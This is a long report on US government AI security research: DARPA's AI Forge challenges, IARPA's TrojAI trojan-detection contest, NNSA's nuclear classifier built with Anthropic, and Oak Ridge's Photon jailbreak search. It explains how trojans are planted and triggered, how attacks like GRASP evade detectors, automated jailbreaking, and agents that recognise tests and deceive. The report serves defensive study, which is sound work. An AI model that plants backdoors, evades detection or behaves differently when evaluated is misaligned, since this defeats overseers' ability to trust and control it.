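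When an agent goes wrong, DARPA wants automatic ways to correct it while it is running. Possible methods include overriding its instructions, taking away its tools, and "activation steering", which changes the numbers inside a model as it works. DARPA repeatedly specifies that these corrections should not degrade performance on the mission, but that may sometimes be impossible. A commander will occasionally have to choose between a slower agent and a less controlled one, and research that measures the loss in performance would be more useful than research that assumes there is none.

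DARPA also asks for evaluations that predict how an agent will behave outside the laboratory. It warns that capable agents can learn to recognise a test and behave differently in it. Besides watching an agent perform a fixed set of tasks, evaluators would disrupt its environment, probe for "deception and goal drift", and estimate the risk of rare but catastrophic failures. DARPA has thus brought back a question that the Action Plan had left out, whether a model might act maliciously on its own, and treats it as a matter of reliability in military use.

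### Robustness against attackers who learn

Several of the robustness challenges assume that prevention will fail. A developer who trains a model on much of the internet cannot check all the data, and DARPA notes that even a small, fixed number of corrupted files can plant a backdoor. DARPA therefore wants ways to limit how much any part of the data can influence a model, and tests that reveal the effects of a backdoor when nobody can find the corrupted files.

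Other challenges concern AI systems that can send thousands of probing attacks a second, and groups of agents in which an enemy has taken over some members. DARPA wants such a group to isolate the compromised agents and finish its task, even if it performs less well. The last of the five challenges is to develop agreed measurements of robustness that officials could use when deciding whether to certify a system, which would continue work that GARD's evaluators began.

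The most debatable challenge is on *continual learning*, in which a model keeps learning from new data while in use. DARPA argues that the benefits outweigh the risks because retraining a model periodically may be too slow in a war. But a guarantee like the one for the road sign holds only while the model stays the same. If the model learns, its margin and its value of L may change, and the engineer has to prove the guarantee again. An enemy could also corrupt the model slowly through the data it learns from. DARPA acknowledges that danger and wants methods that can tell an attack from an ordinary change in conditions and remove bad data without full retraining. It would have been more cautious to ask first whether anyone can certify such a system.

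### How AI Forge awards money

DARPA had said that projects could reach $3 million or more, but GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives a first-round limit of $1.5 million per project, including labour and overhead. If a university charges overhead at 55% of direct costs, about $970,000 is left for research. The limit doesn't cover computing, and teams can request cloud computing or access to advanced models without a fixed ceiling. This access may be worth as much as the money to many university researchers, because they can rarely afford to run large experiments on the best models.

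Riverside Research, a non-profit, runs the competition. Universities submit five-page summaries, and a Governing Council chooses which teams present their ideas at a "Pitch Day". The council then picks the winners, who have 12 months to do the work before demonstrating their results to the same council. This procedure lacks the separate evaluator that made GARD's results credible, and a council that chose a project has some reason to see it as a success. CAISI would be an obvious choice to run independent tests, since it already evaluates agents and belongs to the partnership.

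Each university may submit only one proposal per round, on one challenge. A small college therefore gets as many chances as MIT, but a university with dozens of AI researchers has to discard most of their ideas before any specialist at DARPA sees them.

Only American citizens and permanent residents can lead or jointly lead a project. Other foreign researchers can take different roles if they get approval before the pitch stage. This is a considerable restriction for a programme of open research whose results anyone can use, and it may exclude some of the people best qualified to do the work. It probably reflects the programme's government sponsors, which, apart from NSF and CAISI, are all defence or intelligence bodies, including the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command and IARPA.

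One-year projects suit a field in which the leading models change every few months. GARD began before large language models were widely used, and by the time it ended, its main test cases no longer represented the most advanced systems. A year is enough to build a better sandbox, but more basic challenges, such as developing a causal science of model behaviour, will take much longer. A doctoral student who starts on that problem will still be working on it after the funding ends. Teams can apply again in later rounds, although the challenges may have changed by then.

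The programme has attracted both military officials and people worried about advanced AI. On LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish, the person who reposted Marge's letter to researchers as *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* called the programme's work a crucial step towards getting alignment research used in government and the armed forces. In NSF's announcement, Erwin Gianchandani, who heads its technology directorate, instead looked forward to "advancements in AI capabilities". These hopes are partly compatible, since operators can use an agent for more if they can control it. They could conflict if a team found some use of AI too unpredictable to be safe. DARPA's stated hypothesis is that the research will speed up adoption, which leaves little room for such a finding.

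### The second round of challenges

DARPA has closed the first round. Because projects last a year, their results are unlikely to appear before the second half of 2027.

By October 2026 the agency had revised the list for the next round. According to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the list now has nine challenges instead of 15, and a fourth research area, AI assurance. The change is partly a rearrangement, since a challenge on checking scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise has moved from interpretability to assurance, and assurance also includes a natural successor to the earlier work on predictive evaluation. The new heading still matters because the White House had removed AI assurance from its list of critical technologies two months earlier.

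The list no longer includes separate challenges for poisoned training data, continual learning and groups of agents. Researchers may still propose work on them under broader headings, such as keeping an AI system secure after an enemy has compromised it. The more general list gives applicants more freedom but makes it harder to tell which problems DARPA has decided not to pursue.

DARPA has also added a challenge on controlling "autonomous R&D and experimentation" to AI Forge. In the first round, the automated scientist was only an example in the challenge on sandboxes. The new challenge covers research on keeping AI-run laboratories under control, which the FY2028 priorities memo left out.

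## IARPA research on detecting trojans in AI models

IARPA had been studying hidden backdoors in AI models for years before DARPA made them one of AI Forge's first challenges. It presented its TrojAI programme to possible contractors in February 2019, began the research in 2020 and extended it in 2022, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The four main contractors listed on IARPA's *TrojAI* page are Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International. Several universities worked on their teams.

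IARPA framed the problem around an agency that receives a finished model from a company or a public website and cannot see the training data. The agency must determine from the model alone whether someone has tampered with it.

### How an attacker plants a trojan

Majurski and colleagues use the example of stop signs with yellow squares. An attacker might secretly add 100 pictures of these signs, each labelled "speed limit", to a developer's 10,000 training pictures of road signs. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors across all the pictures. The model can match the labels on the 100 added pictures by learning that a yellow square on a stop sign means "speed limit", while still learning to read ordinary signs correctly from the other pictures.

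NIST made its trojans harder to find by also putting triggers on other kinds of sign and labelling those signs correctly. The model then learned to react only to a particular trigger on a particular kind of sign. In some models the trigger also had to be a certain colour or in a certain place.

An ordinary accuracy test misses a trojan because its pictures do not contain the trigger. If a clean model classifies 99% of 5,000 new pictures correctly, the trojaned one may do just as well. Adding random stickers to the test pictures would rarely help, because ten shapes, ten colours and 20 kinds of sign make 2,000 combinations, and the tester might mistake a single failure for an ordinary error.

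Reese and colleagues describe triggers other than stickers, including photo filters that change the colour of a whole picture, phrases hidden in text, and a patch that makes an object detector overlook one zebra in a herd. They also trained software agents to cross a simulated grid while avoiding lava. A trojaned agent headed into the lava when lava squares in its view formed a cross.

### A contest on sealed models

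NIST and its partners built 19,264 models for the contest, about half of them trojaned. They usually divided each round's models into three sets. Teams received the first, with labels showing which models had trojans, and used it to develop their detectors. NIST kept the second for scoring and held back the third to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the scoring set through repeated attempts.

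Each team packaged its detector as a self-contained program and sent it to NIST, which ran it on a computer with no internet connection. Teams could try again roughly every 12 hours. NIST did not send the test models to the teams because researchers might then have solved the problem by hand, and IARPA wanted software that works without an expert watching.

NIST compared detectors' scores on the second and third sets from the February 2021 image round to check whether teams had exploited the repeated attempts. Detectors did not score much better on the second set, so teams apparently had not. NIST also made the task more realistic over time by giving teams fewer labelled models, from 1,000 in the first image round to 12 in the first round on large language models.

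Building good test models was difficult too. A poorly trained classifier that keeps confusing two signs can look trojaned, so NIST required high accuracy, and it also required most trojans to work reliably. In the first round on large language models, for example, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time. NIST later released many of the models it had left out, with a warning in the public record for *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* that they may be poorly trained. The entry rules kept the contest fair, but they also excluded trojans that work only occasionally, which some attackers would accept.

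### How to read the scores

A detector gives each model a probability of being trojaned. The contest first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which is the average over all the models of

−ln(p),

where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower is better. A detector that gives every model a 50% chance scores −ln(0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.693, without having learned anything.

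Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident errors. Suppose two detectors each judge ten models and both get the same nine right. One is always 99% confident and scores (9 × 0.010 + 4.605) / 10 = 0.47. The other is always 90% confident and gets a lower, and therefore better, score of (9 × 0.105 + 2.303) / 10 = 0.33. Teams soon learned to cap their detectors' confidence and spent a lot of time adjusting probabilities that were already on the correct side of 50%.

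IARPA eventually switched its main measure to the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen trojaned model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A detector with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms in practice, because real trojans are probably much rarer than those in the contest. If one model in 1,000 has a trojan, a detector that catches 90% of trojans but wrongly flags 10% of clean models will flag more than 100 clean models for every trojaned one it finds. Reese and colleagues call false alarms a major problem throughout the programme. They also report that tests of models from public websites had found no coordinated trojan attacks on widely used systems.

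### Inspecting the weights

One family of detectors checks a model's weights for traces of a trojan, without running the model on any images. In the last layer of a classifier, each possible answer has its own group of weights. If a trigger makes the model classify every kind of sign as "speed limit", the model has to give that answer for a much wider range of images than any other, and the weights for that answer often add up to an unusually large number. For example, if the weights for nine answers have totals between 10 and 12 and those for the tenth total 19, the tenth is worth checking as the trojan's possible target.

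Most teams used more general statistics, such as the average and spread of the weights in each layer. They calculated these for models known to be clean or trojaned, then trained a second, smaller model to tell the two groups apart. This can be fast; ICSI's detector took about ten minutes in total for a round of models that classify PDF files as safe or malicious.

Weight-based detection works less well on large models, which have spare capacity where a trojan can make many tiny changes instead of a few conspicuous ones. It also needs many known examples, preferably with the same design as the suspect model. One weight-based method had an AUC of 0.96 on object detectors in 2022. In the next object detection round, which had more varied models and data, its AUC was 0.51 to 0.56, barely better than guessing.

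An attacker can also rearrange a network's neurons without changing its behaviour, which moves the weights to different positions. Sorting the weights by size partly solves this. It raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one set of digit classifiers trained from different random starting points. But for a set of road sign models that started from a shared original, sorting removed useful information and lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80.

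Even when a weight-based detector works, it gives the buyer only a probability that the model contains a trojan. It does not reveal the trigger, so an agency that rejects a model has little proof to show the supplier.

### Reconstructing the trigger

The other family of methods, trigger inversion, tries to recover the trigger. The detector starts with clean pictures of stop signs and adds a patch. It calculates how each pixel of the patch affects the model's score for "speed limit", changes the pixels to raise that score, and repeats. It also tries to keep the patch small. Almost any classifier will misread a sign if the patch is large enough, but a trojaned classifier will misread it with an unusually small one.

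A trojan detector is not told which sign the attacker chose or what the model is supposed to mistake it for. With 20 kinds of sign, there are 20 × 19 = 380 pairs to try. Object-detection models present even more possibilities to check because each picture contains many possible objects. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model in a round where NIST allowed ten minutes. A team including Purdue University reduced this to a few hundred seconds by quickly dropping the less promising possibilities.

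Small patches can also fool some clean models. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut even though nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural" trojans. They are false alarms for a buyer who only wants to know whether a supplier planted a trojan, but they are real faults worth fixing if the buyer wants a safe model.

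Trigger inversion also struggles with large or complicated triggers, such as a filter over the whole picture. A determined attacker can prepare for it too. TrojAI researchers designed an attack called GRASP that makes the model respond less sharply around the trigger, which gives the pixel-by-pixel search little guidance. GRASP evaded the detectors that rely on such searches.

Text needs a different search method because words can't be changed by small amounts. Some teams started with a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary and adjusted the weights, gradually forcing the mixture towards a single word. For large language models, the Purdue team's BAIT method looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence tends to assign unusually high probability to the rest of that sentence once given the first word, even without the trigger.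 BAIT tries each word in the vocabulary as the first word and checks how much probability the model assigns to what follows.

### Results from pictures to language models

The table gives each method's best scores from the final report's main results, with AUC first and cross-entropy second. For some scores, the report does not state whether they come from the sealed models.

| Round | Task | Trigger inversion | Weight inspection |
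|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Road signs | 0.91 / 0.30 | Not given |
| February 2021 | Road signs, harder triggers | 0.93 / 0.34 | Not given |
| March 2021 | Positive or negative reviews | 0.95 / 0.31 | Not given |
| January 2022 | Three language tasks | 0.92 / 0.33 | 0.77 / 0.47 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 / 0.17 | 0.96 / 0.26 |
| September 2022 | Road signs | 0.86 / 0.48 | 0.99 / 0.10 |
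| February 2023 | Object detection, more varied models | 0.93 / 0.28 | 0.75 / 0.64 |
| July 2023 | Agents avoiding lava | 1.00 / 0.11 | 1.00 / 0.05 |
| August 2023 | Answering questions | Not given | 0.97 / 0.25 |
| November 2023 | Android malware | 0.99 / 0.29 | 0.99 / 0.11 |
| February 2024 | Malicious network traffic | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.97 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 1.00 / 0.28 | Not given |

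For the lava result, SRI's detector measured how small changes in an agent's observations affected its choices. Trojaned agents showed little sign of treating lava as something to avoid. The report lists this result under trigger inversion, although the detector did not reconstruct a trigger.

The AUC for trigger inversion mostly stayed above 0.9 even as NIST introduced new tasks and harder triggers. Neither trigger inversion nor weight inspection was consistently better. Weight inspection did best in the September 2022 road sign round, and trigger inversion clearly did best on the varied object detectors. Both did poorly in the network traffic round, where weight inspection had a cross-entropy of 0.97, worse than if it had given every model a 50% chance of containing a trojan.

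The perfect AUC on large language models is the least certain result in the table because that round had only 12 test models. A detector that gets all 12 right could still have a true error rate of about 20%. The Purdue team also tested BAIT on a larger collection of 125 models, most of which the team had made itself, and reported an AUC of 0.98. Five older methods adapted to the same task averaged 0.61. BAIT is good at finding the kind of trojan it was designed for, in which the model repeats a fixed response.

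NIST built a different kind of trojaned model for the October 2024 round. These models answered the question correctly and then began advertising an invented product, often in words they had not seen in training. Searching such a model for one memorised sentence is therefore much less useful. The report's score tables for the two families end before that round.

### What remains undetected

Detectors that did well on one set of models often did badly on another. NIST tested detectors from three early image rounds on models from the other rounds, and several that had done well in their own round did badly. One team's entries became more general with each round, but every team still had to do substantial new work to move from images to text.

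Trojans that work only some of the time are another gap. An attacker who can try a trigger on thousands of users may not mind if it usually fails. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute tested the detectors on models that NIST had excluded because their trojans worked only some of the time. In the August 2023 question-answering round, the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05. On large language models, however, some detectors that had been perfect in the contest did much worse.

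The institute also tried to find trojans by studying a language model's internal activity. A simple probe could usually recognise when a trojan was active, with a median AUC of 0.993, and the signal was clear by about the fourth of 32 layers. But the researchers needed to know the trigger to train the probe. They also tried sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features without labelled examples, but could not identify a feature for the trojan. That experiment compared one trojaned model with one clean one, so it is weak evidence against the technique, though it does show why interpretability is not yet a practical test for buyers.

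Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are "a security crisis" and that their size and subtler triggers make traditional detection methods obsolete. The perfect score of April 2024 does not necessarily contradict this, because it applies to fixed phrases in a few fairly small models. Language models made up only 1% of the models in the contest, and the largest had 9 billion parameters (individual weights), far fewer than the leading models have. A trigger could also be a topic, such as any question about computer science, which gives a detector no phrase to reconstruct. The warning is therefore reasonable, although "crisis" is a strong word for an attack that the programme had not found in real use.

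### Removing a trojan

TrojAI's second phase also covered repairing trojaned models, since discarding an expensive model is wasteful. NIST scored each repair by multiplying the fraction of the trojan's success rate it removed by the fraction of the model's ordinary accuracy it preserved. If a repair cuts the trojan's success rate from 100% to 20% and lowers accuracy from 95% to 90%, the score is 0.8 × (90/95) ≈ 0.76.

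SRI's best method scored at least 0.94 on image classifiers, compared with 0.52 for deleting suspicious parts of the network. Language models were much harder to repair. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best of seven entries scored 0.52 and left the trojans working about two-thirds of the time. Another entry reduced that to 41%, but its repaired models scored only 25% on a four-choice general knowledge exam, no better than guessing. The report treats complete removal as unsolved and recommends combining several defences, including checks on where data and models come from.

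### BENGAL and the question of a successor

IARPA's other programme in this area, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL), covers faults that language models can have even if nobody has tampered with them. An analyst might ask a model to summarise 50 reports in several languages and get back a claim that appears in none of them. IARPA's *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models’ Stripes* explains that intelligence agencies face the same inaccurate, biased and distorted output as private users. IARPA's *BENGAL* page lists rapid summaries of multilingual information among the intended uses.

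IARPA's draft technical description, *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (October 2023), calls the programme a "targeted super seedling" with two phases. The label suggests exploratory research on a smaller scale than TrojAI. According to MeriTalk, IARPA director Rick Muller later said that the agency had chosen the research teams. He wanted to know how bias gets into models and how far they can hallucinate.

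IARPA has since changed how it describes the work. In a December fact sheet, *BENGAL* (2023), it promised to study the "biases, threats and vulnerabilities" of language models, while the programme's web page mentions only threats and vulnerabilities. The change resembles NIST's removal of "AI fairness" from its consortium agreement in 2025, but IARPA has kept "bias" in the programme's name, and the new wording does not show that it dropped any research. BENGAL was still active enough in May 2026 for NIST to give it a group in its renamed consortium.

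IARPA planned BENGAL while TrojAI was still running, and BENGAL addresses a broader question, so it is not a successor to TrojAI. The TrojAI page lists no follow-on programme, and it is unclear whether IARPA has funded more work on trojan detection under another heading. The government's main table of computing research has no row for IARPA, so it does not show whether such funding exists.

The nearest public continuation of TrojAI is AI Forge, which IARPA helps sponsor. Its first-round challenge on poisoned training data was close to TrojAI's problem, but the October 2026 list has no separate challenge on poisoned data. CAISI has had instructions since June 2025 to look for backdoors in foreign models, many of them far larger than any the TrojAI teams tested their detectors on.

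## The Department of Energy laboratories as testing and research sites

The Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design nuclear weapons, and Sandia develops many of the parts. Scientists at these three laboratories know which facts about a weapon are dangerous, have the security clearances to discuss them, and can run a commercial AI model on computers with no connection to the internet. An AI company can easily find out whether its chatbot will talk about nuclear weapons, but it needs such experts to tell whether the answers would help someone build one. Biden's October 2024 memorandum therefore left nuclear risks to the department, which also joined AISI's TRAINS task force.

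For other kinds of testing, the laboratories' main advantage is computing power. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first supercomputer to reach exascale, or a billion billion calculations a second. Researchers there have used it to attack AI models tens of thousands of times an hour.

### Testing a model for nuclear risks

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the nuclear stockpile, began assessing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. According to *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, Anthropic's outline of the arrangement, NNSA staff spent a year red teaming the models in a secure environment, and the agency then had to work out how much it could tell the company.

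Little about a test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge can become public. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, regardless of who produces it. Publishing the test questions would reveal which technical details matter. Publishing graded answers would be worse, because readers could learn which of the model's statements are correct. A hostile government could use even the models' overall scores to choose among them. AISI could publish detailed hacking results in 2024 partly because its challenges came from public competitions.

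Anthropic's account includes no findings from the year of testing, so outsiders cannot judge how dangerous the models were. They do not know whether the testers obtained anything useful to a weapon builder, or whether newer models revealed more than older ones.

NNSA was also interested in using the models, which gave it good reason to find their faults but less reason to publicise them. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the agency and Anthropic had spent more than a year looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top-secret environments.

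### A classifier for nuclear conversations

NNSA's testing led to a safeguard that Anthropic announced in August 2025. The agency wrote a list of indicators that help distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a secrecy level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, and they used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories.

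NNSA and Anthropic could not test the classifier on the most realistic material, because NNSA had to protect secret information and Anthropic had promised its users privacy. Anthropic instead generated artificial prompts from examples that NNSA supplied, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

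The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures also reveal the mix of prompts. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, the share of prompts that were harmful, h, satisfies

0.052 × h = 0.038,

so h is about 0.73. If there were 300 prompts, roughly 220 were harmful, and the classifier missed about 11 of them. The other 80 or so were harmless. With no false alarms in 80 attempts, the true rate on similar prompts could still be almost 4%.

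In ordinary use, hardly anyone asks a chatbot for help with a nuclear weapon, so false alarms can outnumber the real cases, as they could for the TrojAI detectors. If one conversation in 10,000 were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, then in a million conversations it would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. The actual rate of false alarms may be much lower, since most conversations have nothing to do with nuclear subjects.

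Anthropic has found some false alarms since it began running the classifier on some of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current affairs. An automated system that reviews several flagged conversations together then correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's red team who did not know it was running. These examples show that the classifier can work on real conversations, but Anthropic did not publish how many flags were correct or mistaken, so its reliability cannot be calculated from them.

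Anthropic promised to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Other companies can then build similar classifiers without repeating NNSA's work on the indicators, though none is required to. Such a classifier doesn't protect open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the classifier.

Even so, federal specialists in the project tested a model, and their findings led to a working safeguard whose design and scores the company described publicly. AISI's agreements with developers had not visibly produced such a result by January 2025.

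### Attacking models with a supercomputer

Oak Ridge National Laboratory announced its Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) in September 2023 (Ballard, *ORNL launches new Center for AI Security Research*, 2023), about two months before the Commerce Department created AISI. The center was meant to address threats "already present" as governments and companies adopted AI, according to the laboratory's *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research to study AI's impacts*.

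CAISER studies a wider range of systems than CAISI does. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* lists satellite image analysis, biometrics, drones, cyber defence, and AI for monitoring compliance with nuclear agreements. Staff also examine the hardware, data suppliers and people around a model, since any of them may be easier to attack than the model itself. Their work includes models small enough to fit on a microcontroller, a cheap chip found in household appliances.

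The centre's best-documented result is Photon, software that automatically searches for weaknesses in a model. Oak Ridge built it from DeepHyper, a tool for finding the settings that make a neural network perform best, and adapted it to find the attack settings that make a model perform worst. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*, Photon starts with attacks from the scientific literature, tries them on the target model, and refines those that work while continuing to try new approaches. The search ends when further attacks do no more damage.

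Many copies of the attack software run at once and share what they find without a central program. If one copy finds that a certain style of prompt often works, the others can start using it immediately. On Frontier, Photon kept 1,920 graphics processors busy more than 95% of the time and can try 60,000 jailbreak prompts an hour. Oak Ridge estimated that human red teams could need years to do as much.

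That speed matters most for finding rare failures. If a type of jailbreak works on average once in 10,000 independent attempts, a human team that tries 500 prompts has about a 5% chance of seeing it work, while Photon would have a 99.8% chance in an hour. An attacker with a botnet or a large budget could make that many attempts too, so even a weakness this rare is worth finding.

Oak Ridge has published more about Photon's speed than about what it found. The announcement doesn't name the models Photon attacked or give success rates, so it does not show whether Photon finds weaknesses that methods needing less computing power miss. A person or program also has to judge which of the 60,000 answers are harmful. When AISI used a model to grade jailbreak answers in 2024, individual scores were rough, and a search that learns from such scores could end up favoring attacks that the grader scores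 wrongly.

### From FASST to the Genesis Mission

In July 2024 the Department of Energy proposed a much larger AI programme for its laboratories, called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). Its four parts covered scientific data, computing, applications, and safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Senators introduced a bill to authorize the programme, but Congress did not pass it.

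Some of the department's planning from 2024 continued after the change of administration. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) traced the current research topics to a call for ideas in late 2024, in slides for a July 2026 course at Argonne National Laboratory. Offices across the department, including NNSA, submitted 134 proposals for large problems that AI might help solve. Reviewers selected 33 and merged the overlapping ones, leaving 26 areas. The department later chose 21 topics for its first call for research projects.

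Trump signed an order on 24 November 2025 that created the Genesis Mission, as the work is now called. It aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs it. Staff are building the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to give researchers access to AI models, supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories in one place. For example, a materials scientist might describe a problem to an AI agent, which would propose a hypothesis. Other agents would then set up a simulation, design an experiment and send it to a robotic laboratory. According to LifeArchitect.ai's *Genesis Mission datasets*, the order sets a deadline of 21 August 2026 for showing that the platform works on at least one problem.

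The department published 26 national challenges in February 2026. They include fusion energy, quantum algorithms, biotechnology and AI-driven laboratories, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces $293M in AI Research Funding Under Genesis Mission*. Almost all are problems that scientists hope to solve with AI.

Under FASST, trustworthy AI would have had the same standing as computing and data. The Genesis Mission has five technical teams, for infrastructure, data, models, national challenges and partnerships, but none for safety. The infrastructure team is responsible for securing models and data, and the models team's work includes evaluation. Safety research can still be good under this structure, but it has no leader of its own to argue for funding.

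### Pledges and awards

The sums announced for Genesis differ in kind, and only some are awards to researchers.

| Date | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $320 million | Energy Department awards for AI in science |
| March 2026 | $293.76 million | Expected funding for the first open call |
| July 2026 | Over $250 million | Energy Department money for 278 selected projects |
| July 2026 | Over $800 million | Contributions from consortium members, possibly in kind |
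| July 2026 | Over $200 million for FY2026 and $1.3 billion for FY2027 | Defense Department plans |
| July 2026 | Over $100 million | NASA's estimate for the next few years |
| July 2026 | $5 billion | White House pledge for AI in science |
| October 2026 | $159 million | Energy Department awards to 12 larger projects |

Most of the first $320 million for the Genesis Mission went to national laboratories. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that Argonne received $30 million to lead a group developing AI models for science. The money also paid for a shared cloud service and 14 projects on robotics and automated experiments, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025).

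The $5 billion pledged for AI in scientific research is the least certain figure. According to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026), Kratsios told the House Science Committee that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. It is to pay for research awards, datasets and facilities. *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, lists contributions from the Energy Department, the Defense Department and NASA that total about $1.85 billion. About 70% of that was defence money for FY2027, which Congress had not yet appropriated.

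Kratsios also told the committee that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. If the total shrinks while spending on AI for science grows, funding for other research must fall. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* quotes Asad Ramzanali, OSTP's chief of staff under Biden, who raised a similar concern, arguing that Genesis cannot replace the work of other science agencies. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) notes that Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. His denial concerns only one department, so it does not settle where the other agencies will find their share.

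When the Department of Energy announced the 278 projects, it cautioned that selection was "not a commitment" to provide funding and that it could still withdraw during negotiations. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) reports that universities lead 168 of the projects and national laboratories lead 87. The largest project, worth $60 million over three years, uses AI to speed up the building of nuclear power plants and cut their running costs.

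### How much of Genesis is research on the AI itself

The clearest place to look for safety research is the call for projects, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026). One of its 21 topics is the security of AI in scientific work. The department warned there that an attacker could corrupt training data or plant a backdoor to make a model support false scientific conclusions. It asked for research in three areas:

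- tools that attack scientific models automatically and then strengthen them, with measurements of any accuracy lost
- ways to verify where data came from and whether anyone has tampered with it
- systems that detect an attack on a model as it happens and limit the damage

The call has 99 such areas, according to the Livermore slides, so these make up about 3%. Including two areas from neighbouring topics, on AI tools that write provably correct scientific software and on models that can do reliable mathematics, raises the share to 5%. Many projects will also check their own models' accuracy, and a looser count could include them. But checking that a model correctly predicts the strength of an alloy, for example, is part of using AI for science and may teach researchers little about making other AI systems safe.

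The department has not published a budget for each topic, so its spending on AI security can only be roughly estimated. It had selected 297 projects by October 2026, an average of three for each area. At that average, nine projects would deal with AI security. If each received the $750,000 limit for small projects, they would cost less than $7 million together, about a ninth of the award for nuclear power. The total could be several times higher if one of the larger awards went to AI security. At least nine of the 12 larger projects announced in October apply AI to other problems, such as fusion, enzymes, geothermal energy and particle accelerators, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

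The way the department judges proposals probably also lowers the share. Applicants had to show "AI advantage", meaning that AI could do something for their research that older methods could not. Small projects face a review of their progress towards it after six months, and only a small fraction will win a larger award. Showing this advantage would be easier for a team that found a faster way to design a catalyst than for one that found out when scientists should ignore an AI system's advice, even if the second team's work prevented a serious mistake.

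The call is more open than much other federal work, which is an advantage for safety research. Its results must be publishable, and proposals cannot involve restricted nuclear information. Unlike DARPA's AI Forge, it does not require project leaders to be American citizens or permanent residents.

### Projects on trust and security

The University of Texas at Arlington is working with Los Alamos and other partners to make AI safer to use at the department's particle accelerators and X-ray sources. Many of these facilities run on control software called EPICS, and their operators increasingly use AI models to interpret data and guide adjustments. A faulty or compromised model could ruin an experiment before anyone noticed. The team will build a layer of software between the model and the controls that monitors the model's behavior, scores the risk of each output and blocks suspicious ones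 (Lopez, 2026, *UTA selected for landmark DOE AI initiative*). Human operators will see the reasons for each score.

The software has to be fast enough to issue a warning before the model adjusts the equipment. If it blocks good advice too often, operators will turn it off. Dallas Innovates' *UTA Lands DOE Genesis Mission Award to Keep AI Honest* puts the award at $750,000. Small projects last nine months, so the team has time to build a prototype but probably not to run a long trial at a working facility.

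Researchers at the University of Arizona will develop tools that use the laws of physics to make scientific AI more resistant to cyberattacks, according to the Arizona Technology Council. These laws are a useful check because an attacker can falsify a temperature reading more easily than make it agree with the readings from every other instrument in a fusion reactor.

Other projects are harder to classify. UNC Charlotte and Oak Ridge are working on GATEKEEPER, which uses AI to protect isolated research networks (UNC Charlotte, 2026). It is mainly a use of AI for security, although isolated networks could also protect the models inside them. Argonne's new projects include "trustworthy AI infrastructure" for managing experiments, tracking the history of data and spotting unusual patterns, according to 01net's *Argonne to lead AI research projects*. These tools would help scientists check an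 AI system's work, but they are also ordinary good practice in data management.

Most of the laboratories' Genesis work is on subjects other than AI safety. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory leads 16 projects, the most that any of these laboratories has announced. Its *Genesis Mission Awards to Accelerate AI Integration Across PNNL Science Mission* (2026) highlights the electric grid, nuclear plants, geothermal energy and the automation of scientific work. Los Alamos and Sandia together lead 13, which focus on fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, 2026). Livermore leads 10, including one on AI for nuclear and particle physics (DanvilleSanRamon, *Livermore lab leading 10 projects under AI-focused Genesis Mission*, 2026).

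### Evaluating and controlling laboratory agents

The Genesis teams also have to make their own AI systems dependable. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, a fact sheet from April 2026, promises open tools and benchmarks to test each model's robustness, scientific validity, safety and performance on unfamiliar problems. The department gives no budget for this work.

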